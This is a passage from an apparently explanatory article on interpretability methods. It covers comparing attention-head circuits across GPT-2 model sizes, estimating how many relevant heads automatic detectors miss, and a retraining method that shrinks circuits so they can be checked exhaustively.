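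Even if researchers choose the heads perfectly, results can vary between models of the same size. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined GPT-2 Small and five models of the same size that another group had trained with one recipe and different random seeds. It looked for the smallest set of heads that produced a given effect on a task of choosing between two names when their outputs at the last token were exchanged between prompts. With a threshold of 0.95, this set contained two or three heads in the five models and four in GPT-2 Small. If researchers study only one model per size, they cannot tell whether such a difference comes from size or from training.

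### One procedure for every size

The easiest remedy is to run the same detector on every model, including GPT-2 Small, and leave the hand labels out of the comparison. The method is then the same for every model, but the detector's errors may still differ with model size. Yin and Steinhardt relied less on a single cut-off by ablating between 1% and 20% of heads and comparing the whole curves. If one model's curve is lower throughout, the choice of cut-off within that range doesn't change which model is lower, though poor detection in that model could still lower its whole curve.

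The same settings can also give inconsistent labels within a single model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used fixed attention thresholds to label heads and found that 77–87% of labels agreed between different samples of prompts. Researchers should therefore repeat the detection in each model before attributing a change in the number of heads to model size.

### Calibration on the hand-validated circuit

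The hand labels are still useful for measuring the detector's errors in GPT-2 Small. In the worked example, the detector finds 60% of the relevant heads there. Dividing the larger model's drop of 1.8 by 0.6 recovers the true value of 3.0, if the detection rate is the same. The researcher can also ask how wrong that assumption would have to be:

break-even rate = measured drop in larger model / drop from hand-labelled heads in smaller model = 1.8 / 3.0 = 60%

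The larger model depends less on the mechanism only if the detector found more than 60% of the relevant heads there. If it found 40%, the true drop would be 4.5, and the larger model would depend more on the mechanism. Automatic methods can easily find less than 40%. The search by Conmy and colleagues, for example, had 35% recall on the IOI circuit.

The hand-validated circuit has only four induction heads, too few to estimate these rates precisely. If they were a random sample, finding two of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. The heads also belong to one circuit for one task, so they may be easier or harder to detect than similar heads elsewhere. Some methods cannot run on much larger models. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth and colleagues chose GPT-2 Small to compare six algorithms partly because they could not comfortably run all six on any larger model.

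### Checking a sample by hand

Researchers can also check a random sample of the detected heads in every model. For a suspected name mover, they would measure its copy score and repeat the path-patching tests. This takes far less work than tracing a whole circuit, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the share of correct labels. If 15 of 20 sampled heads pass, that share is probably between 51% and 91%.

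Checking only the heads a detector found shows how many of its labels are wrong, but not how many heads it missed, which is the error in the worked example. Estimating the number missed requires checking heads the detector rejected as well. Missed heads are rare in a large model, so a random sample of rejected heads will seldom contain one. Suppose the detector finds six of the ten relevant heads in a model with 1,200 heads, the number in GPT-2 XL. A random sample of 50 rejected heads has only a 16% chance of including any of the four missed heads.

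Sampling more heavily from rejected heads that scored just below the threshold would improve the odds of finding missed heads, provided that missed heads tend to have fairly high scores. They may not, since the induction head L5H8 in the IOI circuit shows only a weak induction pattern. Adding rejected heads with large ablation effects to the sample would help find heads like L5H8, though it could still miss backup heads.

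### Retraining a model to make its circuit checkable

Checking a whole circuit exhaustively is possible only if it is very small. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, which a computer can test one by one, but a circuit with 400 has 2⁴⁰⁰. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, therefore retrains the model so that a smaller circuit is enough for the task. The procedure repeats four steps:

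1. Estimate the importance of every remaining edge with integrated gradients.
2. Cut the least important 30%, replacing what they carry with values from a prompt that has a different answer.
3. Train a small set of added weights so that the model reproduces its original output through the edges that remain.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task is at most 5 percentage points below the full model's and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on other text has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller one.

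Senthil Kumar applied this method to four tasks in eight models, from GPT-2 Small to models with about four billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 task-model pairs, the final circuit had fewer edges than the one EAP-IG found in the original model at comparable accuracy, and the average reduction was 8.1-fold. Cutting edges without retraining gave larger circuits in 29 pairs, so most of the reduction comes from changing the model rather than from a better search. Nineteen circuits were small enough to test every subset of their edges, and 11 of these contained no unnecessary edges.

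On the IOI task, the retrained model's circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which belong to the hand-validated circuit. A circuit of matching accuracy from the original model has 61 heads, 25 of which have documented roles. Retraining removed many heads of unknown function from the circuit, but also left out heads that the original model uses. Senthil Kumar describes the result as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

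The retrained circuit still predicts some of the original model's behaviour. In 10 of the 11 settings where Senthil Kumar could test this, it predicted the original model's errors better than an equally large circuit found without retraining. But the training rewards matching outputs, so the retrained model can produce the same outputs through a different internal mechanism. A head that is essential after retraining may have been one of several that could do the same job in the original model.

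Because the method retrains the model, a final circuit with fewer edges in the larger model may mean that the larger model is easier to compress, even if it didn't originally rely on fewer edges. The number of edges also depends on when the procedure stops. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the retrained circuit kept 453 edges, while EAP-IG needed 240 in the original model. A fair comparison would also require retraining GPT-2 Small, but its hand labels describe the model before retraining.
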